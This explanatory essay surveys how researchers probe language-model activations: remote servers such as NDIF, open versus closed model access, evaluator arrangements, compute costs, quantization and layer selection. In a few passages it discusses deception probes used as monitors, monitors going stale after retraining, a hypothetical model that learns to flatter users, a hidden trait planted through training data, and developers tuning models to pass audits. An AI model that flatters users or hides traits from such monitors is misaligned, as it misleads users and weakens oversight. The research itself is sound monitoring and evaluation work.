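A getter passes a value from the model to the experiment, and a setter passes a value from the experiment back into the model. Collecting activations for a probe takes only getters. Steering takes both, because a getter reads h after layer 10, an operation adds the steering vector, and a setter passes the result to layer 11. The graph that joins the model and the experiment must not contain a loop, so a researcher can't read h at layer 20 and use it to change layer 10 in the same run. Layer 20 can't start until layer 10 has finished.

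Saving only the activations an experiment needs keeps the amount of data manageable. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so one activation vector takes up about 33 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The last-token activations at one layer come to about 330 megabytes for 10,000 texts. Saving every layer at every token would produce over 400 megabytes for a single 100-token text. NNsight also allows training loops inside the graph, so in principle a researcher can train the probe on the server and download only its weights.

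### Compared with renting and with peer-to-peer hosting

The usual alternative to NDIF is to rent a machine, as McKenzie and colleagues did for their probes on Llama-3.3-70B, or to reserve one at a computing centre. The researcher can then choose any model and fine-tune it freely, but must load it and, if it is very large, work out how to split it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed both approaches on Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a reserved machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible because the model was already in memory. Sending the request added about the same delay for every size, and NDIF was faster overall from 3 billion parameters upward. This advantage is greatest for short experiments, since someone who loads a model once and works on it for a week will hardly notice the loading time.

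Petals is a peer-to-peer system in which volunteers each hold a few layers of a model on their own computers and pass activations from one to the next. The researcher's code stays on the researcher's computer, so to change an activation halfway through the model, the researcher has to download it, edit it and send it back. In the NDIF team's tests, Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at simply running a model, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. The team ran private copies of both systems on a single GPU, so the comparison doesn't show how either would perform with a model spread over dozens of volunteers.

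By 2021, Anthropic's staff had a similar tool, Garçon, for the company's own models. Garçon runs any code a user writes, so sharing a copy of the model is unsafe and each user needs a separate one. Intervention graphs let many users share one copy without disturbing each other's experiments.

### What NDIF and eDIF offer

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which presumably means the server must load them first. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists some smaller models, such as gpt-oss-20B, and says NDIF can deploy others on demand, including training checkpoints.

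The two big models on NDIF are both old, and neither is more capable than a good mid-sized model. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and even the updated DeepSeek-R1 of May 2025 has a slightly lower ECI than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Llama 3.1 is still useful for studying the effect of size, since it comes in 8B, 70B and 405B versions.

Hardware is part of the reason. NDIF runs on one machine with eight H200 GPUs, which have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, and six smaller machines with four A40s each. Kimi K3 would need about 1,400 gigabytes even if compressed to four bits per parameter.

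According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is limited to users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, although anyone can run NNsight on their own machines. Users also need the model developer's permission where Hugging Face requires it. NDIF has no closed models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that companies could offer the same kind of access to theirs, because the design lets them keep the weights secret.

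*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller version in Europe. The team ran a pilot in May and June 2025 at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, on a server with eight 48 GB GPUs. The server hosted GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which together took up all eight GPUs. The last two are Llama models that DeepSeek trained on answers from R1, not R1 itself. A partner university also hosted Llama 4 Maverick for further tests. After the pilot, the team planned to keep the server open to selected pilot users and was negotiating for access to H200s.

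Sixteen researchers from seven countries took part. They gave it good ratings, and about half estimated that it saved them 10 to 30% of their time, though few returned feedback. Some waited up to 30 minutes to download activations, and models split across GPUs occasionally crashed.

The sixteen participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8B model, and only occasionally the 70B one. They asked for larger models, but also for compact ones such as Qwen and Gemma 3. This is some evidence that a lack of hardware isn't the main reason researchers study small models. Habit, tools and the wish for quick results also seem to matter, though sixteen people are too few to settle the question.

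### Repeating the work

A drawback of studying the largest models is that few other groups can check the results. Cooney and colleagues found the threshold error in an earlier deception probe because they could rebuild the probe and run it. A similar error in a study of Kimi K3 could go unnoticed for much longer.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reply that AI researchers can share large models as scientists in other fields share expensive instruments. A shared server also makes experiments easier to repeat exactly, because one team can publish its intervention graph as a file and another can send it to the same model without rebuilding the first team's setup. NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used its server or NNsight, though the total doesn't show how many involved a very large model.

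Remote access through NDIF works well for probing, steering and patching the models it hosts. It doesn't help with Kimi K3, which is too large to fit. It is also less useful for SAEs, since eDIF's users complained that they could not train them remotely. Researchers who use a shared server also depend on its operators to keep the model available, whereas they will still be able to use a 27B model on a local disk in five years.

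NDIF recommends that researchers develop a method on a small model on their own machine and then run the same code on a large one remotely. Groups without access to the remote server can then at least repeat the small-model part of the study.

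## How much openness a study needs

Researchers can use a shared server such as NDIF to get activations from the open-weight models it hosts. It doesn't host closed models, and it can't provide training data that developers never published. Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter.

Some consider open weights enough. Wu and Wei, for instance, needed no other access to the model for their probes, and neither did McKenzie and colleagues. Others also want the training data and checkpoints, because the finished weights don't show what a model learned from, or when. Still others argue that researchers must study the deployed closed model, because it is the one people use and the one that could harm them. Its developer can do this directly, but outsiders need special access.

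### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) make a systematic case for open models in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They start from the conclusions a researcher wants to draw, and consider only those that should still hold the next time someone runs the model. They find that closed models hinder such conclusions through versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

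A closed model can change while its name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's performance varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part of that test, because neither version is still available. A company could prevent this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions running and guaranteeing that they stay the same, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that does all three. Downloaded weights stay fixed, but the hardware and software used to run them can still affect the results, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to report both.

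It is hard to tell which part of a closed product caused a behavior, because the product contains more than a language model. The company may add a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text), web search, output filters or hidden reasoning steps. If the product refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. With open weights, a researcher can run the model alone and then add other components one at a time.

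Information restriction means that researchers often can't answer their question from text output. In one of Michaelov and colleagues' examples, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something as a substitute. The researcher wants to know whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The model's top choice may be neither word, in which case the researcher can't tell from the output which of the two is more probable. The researcher could ask the model which sentence makes more sense, but that tests its ability to answer questions about sentences, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Some companies return a few output probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose internal states are available.

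They reach these verdicts:

| Researcher's goal | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can verify, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain a model from its behaviour | Only in principle | Yes |
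| Explain a model from its internal states (mechanistic interpretability) | No | Sometimes |

"Only in principle" means that the company would first have to fix one or more of the three problems.

The "No" in the last row follows almost directly from the definition of a closed model, which gives outsiders only text. More informatively, they know of no company that makes an exception. The "No" doesn't apply to developers' own staff, who have trained probes on models such as Gemini and Claude.

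One objection to using open models is that only closed models may have the abilities a researcher wants to study. Michaelov and colleagues reply that outsiders can't compare closed models fairly, so reported performance alone is a poor reason to choose one. This is a good answer to a linguist who picks the model at the top of a leaderboard, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular product is safe, and they don't claim that it does. They recommend currently deployed systems for research on how AI affects people, and they consider closed models suitable for studying possible harms, where even one documented case can matter. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a study makes a claim about language models in general or about one company's product.

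### A question that weights cannot answer

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reports interviews with 12 AI researchers about the access they needed. One wanted to know how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes behaviours that it doesn't directly target. RLHF trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. The researcher said that without the training data, it is hard to know what to conclude from a worrying behaviour. The model may have copied the behaviour from the data, or it may have generalised from examples that contained nothing like it.

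Suppose a model has started to flatter its users. A researcher with the weights might find a direction that tracks flattery, delete it and see the flattery stop. This would show how the model produces flattery, but not why it learned to. The researcher would need the training data to tell whether the model learned from examples of flattery. If thousands of training examples contained flattery, the developer could remove them and train again. If none did, cleaning the data wouldn't help, and similar training could produce other unexpected behaviors.

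Poor information about how a model was trained can also lead to wrong explanations. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming it had gone through RLHF. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the model had not. The same mistake can happen with an open-weight model if its developer publishes the weights but not the training method.

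### What checkpoints add

For questions about when a model learned something, researchers need checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used them to study binding, the ability to remember which thing goes with which. Their main experiments used Pythia, an older family of small, fully open models. Each trial works as follows:

1. The prompt pairs six names with six one-word tasks, for instance "lock: balance" and "mutex: queue".
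2. A block of distracting tokens follows.
3. The prompt ends with a question in the form "The task for mutex is:", and the model should answer "queue".

The name-task pairs change at random from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by learning which name usually goes with which task. The probe reads the activation at the last token in a fixed middle layer and predicts which of 25 possible tasks is correct. Picking at random from the six tasks in the prompt would give an accuracy of about 0.167.

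Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a new probe at each checkpoint. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, accuracy rose during training and ended between 0.65 and 0.71. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, it stayed near 0.167 with no clear rise. The gap between the larger and smaller models therefore grew during training, but among the three larger models, a nearly sevenfold range in size had little effect on final accuracy.

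The final scores depend heavily on the set-up. In a second version of the experiment, with separate analysis code and a different way of choosing the layer, accuracy on the 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.261 to 0.972 during training. Accuracy rose in both versions, but the final levels differ so much that the narrow range from 0.65 to 0.71 is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The probes may also depend on the wording of the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model with a prompt template that the probe had not seen. A probe on the final layer identified the right task in only 14% of the trials that the model got wrong.

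They also tried to correct the model's errors by steering. At a chosen layer, they added a direction that pointed from the model's wrong answer towards another answer. In one version, they supplied the correct answer as the target. In another, the probe chose the target. As a control, they added a random direction of the same length. The table gives the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

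| Training step | Errors | Fixed with the correct target | Fixed with the probe's target | Fixed with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

A study of the finished model alone would have had only the bottom row. The middle row shows that steering could already fix most errors at step 8,000, provided that it had the right target. With the probe's target it fixed far fewer. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the two versions are identical whenever the probe picks the correct answer, so on the model's errors

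P(fixed, correct target) − P(fixed, probe's target) = P(probe wrong) × D

where D is the difference between the two success rates on the trials where the probe was wrong. D can't exceed 1. At step 8,000 the left side is (239 − 56)/298, or about 0.61, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 61% of the errors. At step 143,000 the same calculation gives at least 25%. The probe may well have improved between the two steps, but these are only lower limits. The model may also have become easier to steer, and the saved totals can't separate the two explanations.

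In the same study, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The accuracy of probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. A probe used as a monitor can therefore go out of date when the model changes, so the versioning problem is as serious for probes as for benchmark scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also report results for OLMo-2, a more recent fully open family. Probe accuracy rose over 14 checkpoints of the 1B model and 17 of the 13B model, ending at 2.33 and 1.58 times chance. For the 7B model they had only six checkpoints, all from early in training, and found no clear trend. Readers can't fully check these results because Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't release the code that produced them, which would show how they built the trials and chose the layers. The choice of layer can matter a good deal,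 and they discarded one of their older Pythia analyses because it had picked the best layer using the test data. The developers of OLMo-2 published their data, code and checkpoints, but readers also need the researchers' code to repeat the study.

### Proposals for structured access

Outsiders can do none of this on a closed model unless its developer helps. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep their models on their own servers and allow controlled interactions with them. Users could then benefit from a model without being able to copy it or use it dangerously.

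Bucknall and Trager applied this idea to 66 safety papers and found that researchers' choice of model depended on the access they needed. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built, nine studied open-source models and two used a mixture. None relied only on a company's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send text to a model. Seven of the 12 researchers they interviewed said that a lack of access determined which projects they could carry out.

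Bucknall and Trager therefore propose a "research API" for trusted researchers. The developer's server could train a probe for researchers and return only the scores, so they wouldn't necessarily have to see the activations. This would work much like NDIF, except that the developer would decide what leaves the server. However, the features Bucknall and Trager recommend first are information about the model, output probabilities, stable versions, fine-tuning and families of related models. This list doesn't include access to activations, although they expect such access to become important if interpretability methods mature.

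Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, go further. They distinguish these kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations.
- White-box access includes all weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error), as well as the ability to fine-tune.
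- "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any procedure on the model indirectly, but not copy its weights.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

Under this scheme, probing a closed model needs only de facto white-box access, so the developer can keep the weights private. Finding out whether a behaviour came from the training data also needs outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't cover the vast range of possible inputs by querying alone. They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

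Black-box tests produce results that come from the actual system and are faithful to how it would behave in practice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues. A probe on a bare model can miss the effect of filters or a system prompt. But black-box results apply only to the inputs the auditor tried and the version running that day. Auditors who want to know how a product behaves and why need both kinds of test.

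Companies have reasons to refuse deeper access to their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from output probabilities alone. Access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, inviting evaluators on site and using confidentiality agreements. They base this partly on practice in other industries, and admit that some of the most protective technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use.

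### What outsiders could see in 2026

Outside access improved during 2026, but mostly for a few chosen evaluators. In January, Charnock and colleagues reported that companies often limited external evaluators to black-box access, sometimes plus the model's written reasoning, and gave them days rather than weeks. Evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, while under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

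The code also commits the companies that sign it to give independent evaluators sufficient access, including to internal components where appropriate, but it doesn't define what that means in practice. In May, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) found in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report supported by Google, that there was still no agreed framework for matching types of evaluation to levels of access. They use a scale from Charnock and colleagues on which evaluators at the middle level can read selected activations and those at the highest level can read all of them. The scale only describes what a company could offer, and a company that calls its access "sufficient" may still offer no activations.

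The biggest change came in October, when Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share other information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

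Neither article mentions whether METR can read activations or train probes. The ban on architecture details could make it hard to publish such work in full, because the weights of a linear probe reveal the model's width and a layer-by-layer chart reveals its depth. METR could still publish scores, but readers would have less information to check them against.

The right to publish is separate from access. Earlier in October, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express cited unnamed sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' reports during talks. Anthropic replied that this wasn't an accurate account of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports. Under the later agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined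 categories. METR can publicly dispute the removals without revealing the removed information.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Companies also choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator although the two already ran a joint business group.

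### What each choice costs

A researcher who has only the weights of a model can't study where a behaviour came from or when it appeared. This matters little for many probing studies, because researchers can test whether a probe recognises harmful requests, or still works after fine-tuning, without knowing the training data. The bigger risk is that the model saw the test texts in training, which may inflate its results without anyone noticing. Researchers can reduce that risk by writing new texts.

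Fully open models have few practical drawbacks apart from the small number available. Michaelov and colleagues name only Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples of the most open families. Checkpoints take a reasonable amount of storage. At two bytes per parameter, 17 checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model come to about 440 GB, close to what McKenzie and colleagues stored for under $10 a month. Downloading the weights can take longer than the computation, as it did for Ravulapalli and Chadha.

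The limited capability of fully open models is a more serious problem. In one test, the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model answered only 32% of the binding questions correctly. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees used a similar task to question whether it is worth studying the mechanisms of a model that can't do the task being studied. OLMo-3, at up to 32 billion parameters, should be a better choice for harder tasks, but a researcher who needs several model families to check a finding will soon run out of fully open ones.

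Closed models include the systems that matter most, but other researchers can't independently reproduce what a developer or its chosen evaluator finds inside them. METR's access helps, since a second group can now question Anthropic's staff and look at internal evidence. But a third group still can't rerun an experiment, and METR could repeat its own only on systems that Anthropic controls. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same model after newer versions replace it. Otherwise, a published result may become impossible to test once the model is no longer available.

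## What probing costs at each model size

Once a researcher has a model's weights, the remaining limits are practical. Probing takes computing resources to hold the model in memory, run it over the texts, store the activations, and fit the probe. All four steps need more resources as the model gets larger, but fitting a linear probe usually needs far fewer than the others.

### Formulas and a worked example

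At 16-bit precision each parameter takes up two bytes, so

memory for the weights = 2 bytes × parameters.

That comes to 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. The rule matches measurements in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, where Qwen3-14B takes up about 28 GB. The rule gives a minimum, because the GPU also needs room for temporary values while it processes a batch of texts.

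Running the model takes about

2 × parameters × tokens

operations, since each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which is small for texts of a few hundred tokens.

Saved activations take up

tokens × layers × width × 2 bytes,

counting only the tokens and layers that the researcher saves.

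To fit a linear probe on one activation per text, the computer goes through the data many times. Each pass takes about

4 × texts × width

operations, half to compute the scores and half to work out how to change the probe's weights.

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each, or five million tokens in total, and wants to probe three Llama models. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives their dimensions, and the formulas give the rest:

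| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers × width | 32 × 4,096 | 80 × 8,192 | 126 × 16,384 |
| Weights at 16 bits | 16 GB | 140 GB | 810 GB |
| Operations to run the model | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPU time to run the model | 3 minutes | 29 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Activations, every layer and token | 1.3 TB | 6.6 TB | 20.6 TB |
| Activations, last token at every layer | 2.6 GB | 13 GB | 41 GB |
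| Operations to fit a probe at every layer | 5 × 10¹² | 3 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹³ |

The GPU times assume 400 trillion operations per second on one GPU. After careful tuning, Meta reached 380 to 430 trillion per H100 when it trained the 405B model. A simple research script could easily be ten times slower, in which case the 405B model would need about 28 GPU-hours. The last row assumes 1,000 passes over the data for each probe.

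Even with that generous allowance, fitting a probe at every layer takes less than a ten-thousandth of the operations needed to run the model. Wu and Wei don't count fitting in their measure of compute. They multiply the number of parameters by the number of labels, which rises with the computation needed to run the model on the training texts.

Probes look even less compute-intensive as monitors. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe uses about a millionth of the compute of a language model doing the same job. The formulas give a similar ratio, since their attention probe has two lists of 8,192 weights and needs about 33,000 operations per token, while an 8B monitor needs 16 billion. But the comparison assumes that a company is already running Llama-3.3-70B to answer its users, so collecting the activations requires no extra run. A researcher who runs the model only to collect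 activations has to count the compute for the whole run.

Memory is the main obstacle with mixture-of-experts models, because the memory formula uses the total number of parameters while the formula for operations uses only the active number. *What Broke & Why* reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 62 GB, more than twice as much as the dense Qwen3-14B, yet generates text about 60% faster. Mistral Large 4 would need about 2 TB for its weights but fewer operations per token than a dense 70B model.

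### Saving fewer activations

Storing all the activations is rarely sensible. At the rate McKenzie and colleagues paid for storage, 20.6 TB would cost up to about $500 a month. The time needed to write the files may be a bigger problem. At one gigabyte per second, this would take almost six hours, whereas 16 GPUs at the speed assumed above could compute the activations in about ten minutes.

Keeping only the last token divides the total by 500 in this example. Keeping only some layers reduces it further. Wu and Wei read activations for their last-token probes at five relative depths (0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0) in most model families and at eight in Gemma-4. Five layers of Llama 70B would take up 0.8 GB instead of 13 GB.

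The last token isn't always enough, as McKenzie and colleagues found with high-stakes conversations. In their tests, however, averaging over all tokens did almost as well as the attention probe, and it did best when training data were scarce. Averaging also saves space, because for a linear probe

(1/n) Σₜ w·hₜ = w·((1/n) Σₜ hₜ).

The average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation. A researcher can therefore store one averaged activation per layer, which takes no more space than the last token's activation, and fit the same probe. This doesn't work for attention probes, or for probes that take the highest token score, because both need each token's activation separately.

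A researcher can also train the probe while the model runs, using each batch of activations to update the probe and then discarding it. This suits probes that read every layer and token. Wu and Wei's all-layer probe reads about 200 kilobytes per token on Qwen2.5-7B, so storing the activations for a million texts at their limit of 512 tokens would take about 100 TB. But each further pass over the data, or a new probe design, requires running the model again, so stored activations are better for a researcher who expects to try many probes.

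Once the researcher has chosen a layer to probe, the later layers are unnecessary because they can't affect its activations. The first 32 of Llama 70B's 80 layers take up less than 60 GB, so a probe at layer 31, like McKenzie and colleagues' main probe, could in principle run on a single 80 GB GPU instead of two. This only works for existing text, because the model needs all its layers to generate new text.

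### Lower-precision weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-bit weight takes one byte and a 4-bit weight half a byte, plus a little extra for scaling factors. In *What Broke & Why*, Qwen3-30B-A3B shrinks from about 62 GB to 34 GB at 8 bits and 18 GB at 4 bits. At half a byte per weight, Llama 70B would shrink from 140 GB to about 35 GB, and the 405B model from 810 GB to a little over 200 GB.

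These savings let small groups work with larger models. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) ran 4-bit models of about 70 billion parameters on a single A6000, a 48 GB workstation GPU. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used 4-bit weights to train on top of Llama 405B on one machine with eight H100s.

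Hollinsworth and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on whether quantization harms probes. They trained a linear probe at the middle layer to detect deceptive answers, and used it to decide which answers needed a more careful labeller. On Llama 8B and 70B, the probe's AUROC and false-alarm rate were the same with 4-bit as with 16-bit weights. They quantized only the attention and MLP matrices and kept the embeddings and normalisation layers at 32 bits. This is encouraging, but the task was so easy that all their probes had an AUROC above 0.98 on data like their training data, so a small loss would be hard to see.

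Fu and colleagues compared truth probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 16-bit and 4-bit weights. They used statements on six topics, such as cities, inventors and Spanish vocabulary, and tested each probe on a topic it hadn't been trained on. In both versions, accuracy rose sharply from the lower to the middle layers and then stayed close to 1. True and false statements were most clearly separated, relative to the spread within each group, in the original 16-bit model. Quantization may therefore reduce this separation slightly without making probes less accurate, at least on easy statements.

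Their tests of the models' own answers show that 4-bit methods vary in quality. On statements joined by "and", Qwen2.5-14B judged 92% correctly at 16 bits. A 4-bit version made with GPTQ got 93%, but one made with AWQ, another popular method, got only 74%. The damage can be severe at 2 bits. One 2-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 49% on negated statements, down from 93%.

Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, measured how much quantization changes a model's activations. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format and ran both versions on the same texts. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points, but the final activation differed from the original by about 15 to 25% of its length, depending on the texts. The two activations had nearly equal lengths and an average cosine of about 0.98, so they differed mostly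 in direction. The difference stayed this small partly because the error each layer added tended to point against the error from earlier layers, so the two partly cancelled. In a model with random weights, the errors cancelled far less, and the relative error was 6.7 times as large.

Quantization error affects a probe's score only through its component along the probe's direction, w. If quantization changes an activation by Δh, the score before the sigmoid changes by w·Δh. An error spread over thousands of directions may have only a small component along w, which could explain why a probe still works after a 20% change in the activation. But that component isn't guaranteed to be small. A probe trained on 16-bit activations may also need a new threshold on a 4-bit model, so it is safer to train and use a probe at the same precision.

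Quantization can also change the behaviour under study. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examined models that had picked up a hidden preference for pandas from training data written by another model. At 4 bits the models were still fluent, but the strength of the preference shifted sharply. An equally strong preference stayed stable in models that had been trained openly to have it. Researchers who work with quantized model organisms could therefore probe a weaker or stronger version of the trait than they intended. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found that a quantized model could keep the same accuracy while getting some questions newly right and others newly wrong, so average scores won't reveal every problem.

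On this evidence, 4-bit weights are a reasonable choice for a linear probe on a clear-cut property when the model could not otherwise be run. On smaller models, rerunning a few hundred texts at 16 bits is a way to check the results with little compute. On the 405B model, that check needs enough hardware to run the model at 16 bits, which quantization was meant to avoid.

### From one machine to several

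An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, and a standard machine holds eight, for a total of 640 GB. Llama 8B fits on one GPU, and the 70B model needs at least two. At 16 bits, the 405B model doesn't fit on one machine, so Meta runs it on 16 GPUs across two machines. The newer H200 has about 141 GB, so one machine with eight of them can hold the model with about 300 GB to spare.

The weights may take up only part of the GPU memory an experiment needs. *Context is Key* (2024), a benchmark for forecasting with text, used one H100 to run one forecasting method with Llama-3-8B but eight with Llama-3-70B, four times the minimum needed to hold the weights. It dropped Llama-3.1-405B for this method because a single test case needed more than 24 H100s. Simple probing needs much less memory, since the researcher can run a few texts at a time and keep only the relevant activations.

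There are two main ways to split a model across GPUs. Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into pieces, so all the GPUs work on the same layer. This needs very fast connections, which the GPUs inside one machine have. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a different block of layers. Meta used both to train the 405B model, splitting each layer across eight GPUs and the stack of layers into 16 stages. With pipeline parallelism, the activations at layers 10 and 100 may be on different machines, and the researcher's code has to collect them from both.

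That extra code is a large part of the engineering difficulty that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect keeps researchers on smaller models. Their example is a 530-billion-parameter model that needs about 1 TB of GPU memory just to load. Researchers can avoid the problem by using a shared server remotely, if one hosts the model they want.

Rental prices vary between providers and change often, so GPU-hours are a better basis for planning. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the slow run on the 405B model, which takes 28 GPU-hours, would cost about $84. But two eight-GPU machines cost $48 an hour at that price even when idle, so an eight-hour day of debugging would cost $384. *What Broke & Why* recommends adding 20 to 30% to a budget for failed runs, which seems low for someone splitting a model across machines for the first time.

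### More weights than labels

Larger models also have wider activations, and a wide activation makes it easier for a probe to fit its training data by chance. Suppose a linear probe on activations of width d has n training texts with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and the researcher wants

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every text i.

This is a set of n equations with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning they have no special alignment, there is an exact solution for any labels. With a width of two, for example, a straight line can split any three points that aren't all on one line, however they are labelled. Four points at the corners of a square can't always be split, because no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

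The limit is 4,097 texts for Llama 8B, 8,193 for the 70B model and 16,385 for the 405B model. If the researcher in the worked example trains on 8,000 of the 10,000 texts, a probe on either of the larger models can reach a perfect training score even with randomly shuffled labels. A probe on the 8B model often can too, because the ability to fit random labels declines gradually above the limit. At twice the limit, or 8,194 texts, the probe can still separate half of all possible labellings.

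Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, makes such a chance fit less likely to mislead. A common penalty is

λ‖w‖²,

where λ sets how heavily large weights count against the probe. A high λ forces the probe to rely on patterns that many texts share, because fitting a few odd examples usually takes large weights. But if λ is too high, the probe ignores real signal as well. Wu and Wei tried eight values from 0.0001 to 1,000 for each of their last-token probes, after rescaling the activations to a common spread. A grid like this is affordable because each fit costs so little.

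Held-out texts are then the real test of a probe, provided they are separate from the training texts. Wu and Wei excluded one public sycophancy dataset, built from a single template, because of 53.6% label leakage between its training and test sets. In their own data, they kept each matched pair together on one side of the split.

Separate texts can still share words that reveal their labels. Wu and Wei trained a simple classifier that sees only which words and word pairs a text contains, and it reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14 publicly available safety datasets where they could score it. A probe on those datasets may therefore score well by picking up on vocabulary. The word classifier doesn't need a language model, so there is little reason not to run it for comparison.

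Wu and Wei found that larger models needed fewer labels despite their greater width, because the property was easier to read in them.

### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

The best test score from a layer sweep can overstate a probe's performance, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose the activations contain no information about the property, so the true AUROC is 0.5 at every layer. With 100 positive and 100 negative test texts, chance moves each score by about 0.04 in either direction. If the layers were independent, the best score would average about 0.58 over 32 layers, 0.60 over 80 and 0.61 over 126. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller, but a reader who saw only the best score could still mistake 0.60 for a weak signal. Most of the inflation comes from taking the best of many layers, and going from 32 layers to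 126 adds only about 0.02 before rounding. With a test set of 36,000 texts, like Wu and Wei's, the best of 80 layers would average about 0.51.

The simplest remedy is to fix the layer in advance. Hollinsworth and colleagues always used the middle layer, which also means storing only one layer. But the middle may suit some model families better than others, since the best depth varies between them. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validation on their training data, which takes more work but keeps the test sets out of the decision. Wu and Wei chose both the depth and the penalty separately for each random draw of training texts, and scored each probe once on the test set.

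For a large model, a small pilot can reduce both storage and bias. The researcher runs 500 training texts, saves the last token's activations at every layer, and uses cross-validation to pick a few promising layers. This takes about 0.7 GB on Llama 70B. The main run then saves activations from only those layers, and the researcher doesn't use the test texts until after choosing the final probe.

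## Whether probes work better on larger models

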